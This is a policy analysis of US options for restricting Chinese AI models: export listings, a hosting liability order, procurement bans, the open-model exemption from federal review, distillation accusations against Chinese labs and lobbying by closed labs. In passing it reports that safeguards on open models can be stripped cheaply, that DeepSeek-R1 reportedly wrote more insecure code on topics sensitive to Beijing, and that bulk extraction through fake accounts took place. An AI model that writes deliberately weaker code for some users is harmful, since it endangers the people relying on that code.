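An Entity List designation controls what Americans send to a company, such as AI chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the list, but its GLM-5.2 still spread quickly among American developers. This casts doubt on a source's claim to Axios that listing Chinese developers would effectively cut off American access to their models. However, a listing may scare off some buyers, and it makes the developer's next model harder to build.

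Sanctions would usually stop Americans from paying a company or signing contracts with it. The effect would depend on the model's licence. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to have a "separate agreement" with Moonshot. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, the large American hosts could not lawfully offer Kimi K3. GLM-5.3's permissive licence requires no such agreement, so sanctions on Z.ai would give a host much less reason to stop offering that model.

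The liability order would have made hosting Chinese models a financial risk for cloud companies. For example, a company that earned $1 million a year from hosting them and would lose $100 million in a breach could expect to lose money if the annual chance of a breach exceeded 1%. Hosts would also have had to guarantee the models' security, which none could honestly do, since attackers can sometimes trick American models too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* calls the plan a de facto ban on cloud providers serving these models and argues that it would drive business to competitors without accomplishing anything. The order would have had less effect on companies running the models on their own servers, though its wording might have covered them too.

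A supply-chain rule would be the most powerful of these tools, because the Commerce Department could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to servers in China. Just Security describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. Officials could similarly target Moonshot alone or ban a class of models for specified uses.

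A ban on using the models would be hard to enforce, because officials might not know which products contain them. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it, according to IANS. The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee compare the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Models are harder to find than radios on towers, because a company can rename a model and build it into another product. The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

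Their own evidence suggests that replacing a model may be easier than finding it. DoorDash would need six months to replace one model, but the company said it could switch almost immediately for most of its other uses. The Huawei comparison is therefore more useful as an argument for disclosure than as an estimate of removal costs.

### Rules for government buyers

Restrictions on government use have gone furthest. On October 19 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to every model from a foreign adversary, but Congress had not passed it by then.

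According to Frontado's *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026), the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in June. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that this bars them from direct defence contracts and that Alibaba denied having military ties. The ban applies to companies rather than models, so it does not obviously cover a supplier that downloads Alibaba's Qwen for free without signing anything with the company.

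Two bills would close that gap for government work. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from ten Chinese developers and "derivative models" made from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on October 1, would stop agencies from buying software that relies on restricted models, including software from American companies. Composer 2 could fall under either bill. As of mid-October, the House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

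These rules leave private buyers free to choose Chinese models but could still affect them indirectly. A software company with one federal customer may drop the Chinese model for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions of its product. In July, a source told Axios that something "slower and more durable" than a ban was already happening through procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on companies. Events in the following months fit that description fairly well.

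### The exemption for open models

Three unnamed people said in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) that the voluntary review framework does not apply to open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a slightly narrower exemption, in which the text does not restrict open models after their release. Under that wording, officials might still ask an American company to show them an open model before releasing it.

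Critics say this burdens American closed models but not their Chinese rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to the "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

A closed American model may wait up to 30 days for government review, while Moonshot released Kimi K3 without submitting it. The exemption for open models did not cause this imbalance. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 before the framework was finished, when the June order made no exception for open models, and the company could decline to take part. It could still decline if officials removed the exemption. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

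The change would most likely affect American developers that publish their weights and want good relations with Washington, such as Nvidia. That would hurt the companies the administration hopes will compete with China. In July, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, spoke of "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. To put American closed models and Chinese open ones on equal terms, the government would have to drop its review of the American models or restrict the hosting and purchase of the Chinese ones. Chinese developers are not currently subject to American review, but Beijing has its own approval system for public AI services.

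The exemption is harder to defend on security grounds. It covers even models as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, although the review was set up to check hacking skill. The two House committees say anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The government can test an open model after its release, but by then it can only warn defenders.

### The distillation accusations

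Supporters of restrictions also argue that Chinese developers took some of their models' abilities from American ones through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Supporters object to developers collecting a competitor's outputs in bulk, often through fake accounts.

In 2025 David Sacks cited "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of doing the same to Claude. It alleged 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. OpenAI made similar allegations to Congress that month. In April the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to work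 with companies to detect and punish such campaigns, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would allow sanctions. China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless.

On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the six had collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests. Other developers can use these details to look for the same patterns.

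According to CyberScoop, the agencies also called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". This claim is harder to accept for Kimi K3. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build it, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, three in June and 15 in July. Fable's outputs could therefore have influenced only the last stage of training, though Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed but was far from the only factor. He also quotes researcher Gavin Leech's guess that it accounted for 15% of Kimi K3's unusually large benchmark gains.

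Even if every accusation is true, banning American companies from using the models would be a poor punishment. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, so a ban would cost those developers little revenue at first, while the American companies would have to replace the models. The developers would lose influence and possibly future licence fees. Blocking the developers' accounts would do more to stop the copying.

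In October, Anthropic limited users' ability to alter past conversations, introduced a system to detect bulk extraction and banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to Zhou, the company said these changes reduced the amount of reasoning text that others could extract by 90% to 99%, but also reduced revenue and caused some disruption for legitimate users. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action. They would work well only if other American developers adopted them too, because a blocked company can send its questions to a less protected model.

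### Whether closed labs want protection from open ones

A few days after Kimi K3's release, Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He called them a duopoly, meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The New York Times reported that both companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security.

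In public, the two companies asked for less than that. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Anthropic declined to comment. In February it had complained that competitors were using distillation to acquire "powerful capabilities" cheaply, though it accepted that the technique can be legitimate. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) likewise describes the stated aim of American AI companies as regulating distillation. The companies may have lobbied for more in private, but the evidence for that comes from unnamed people.

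Both companies would gain from a ban, whatever their motives, because it would remove cheap competition that holds down their prices. A ban would also hurt American startups that build on Chinese models, because powerful American alternatives are limited at best, according to Axios.

Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. According to The Decoder, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their market position. Nvidia's Jensen Huang became the most visible opponent. Open models that run on any suitable hardware help Nvidia sell chips. Christopher Padilla, the former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

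The security arguments therefore have to be judged separately, and they support narrower measures than a ban. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when prompts touched on topics sensitive to Beijing. That is a good reason to keep the model out of power grids and weapons software. The House committees also cite attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the intruder used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, but barring American companies such as Airbnb from using Qwen would not have prevented those attacks.

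Just Security opposes a rushed ban, arguing that businesses and allies would find it arbitrary without published evidence. It proposes testing Chinese models, setting standards that apply to American models too, and basing any restrictions on the test results. It estimates that $60 million a year would allow CAISI to test regularly.

Dean Ball predicted in July that officials would not wait for such evidence. Ball, the former Trump adviser, was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. He guessed that the administration would eventually create a lot of "regulatory risk" for companies that used Chinese open models. For example, agencies could warn of possible backdoors, a step that he wrote "needn't be that well justified," and regulated companies would then avoid the models.

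The technology entrepreneur Will Manidis took Ball's post as a call to "clear the American market of a cheaper frontier competitor", and his reply spread widely. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the post, thinks Manidis misread a prediction. Ball later described himself as a longtime supporter of open models who was reporting where policy was heading, whether he liked it or not. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by a researcher who works on open models, also says Ball personally supports them.

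Ball's record supports him, but Manidis's reading was understandable. Ball wrote that "you probably don't want" to frighten the big cloud companies and that there was "a happy middle ground", which sounds like advice. He was also an OpenAI executive describing a policy that would help his employer.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects to the policy itself, regardless of who supports it. A government that accuses a foreign company of dumping normally has to prove that the price was too low and that domestic firms suffered. The article argues that vague official warnings would have the same effect as protectionism without requiring this proof. It also questions whether free models could be predatory, because it is unclear how their developers would later recover their losses. Moonshot's licence suggests that developers could do so by charging large hosts fees, though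 a company that disliked the terms could keep an older model or choose a rival's.

Ball's prediction has come only partly true. The September advisory was more than a vague warning, because it accused named companies of copying American models and described their methods. It did not accuse them of putting backdoors in their own models.
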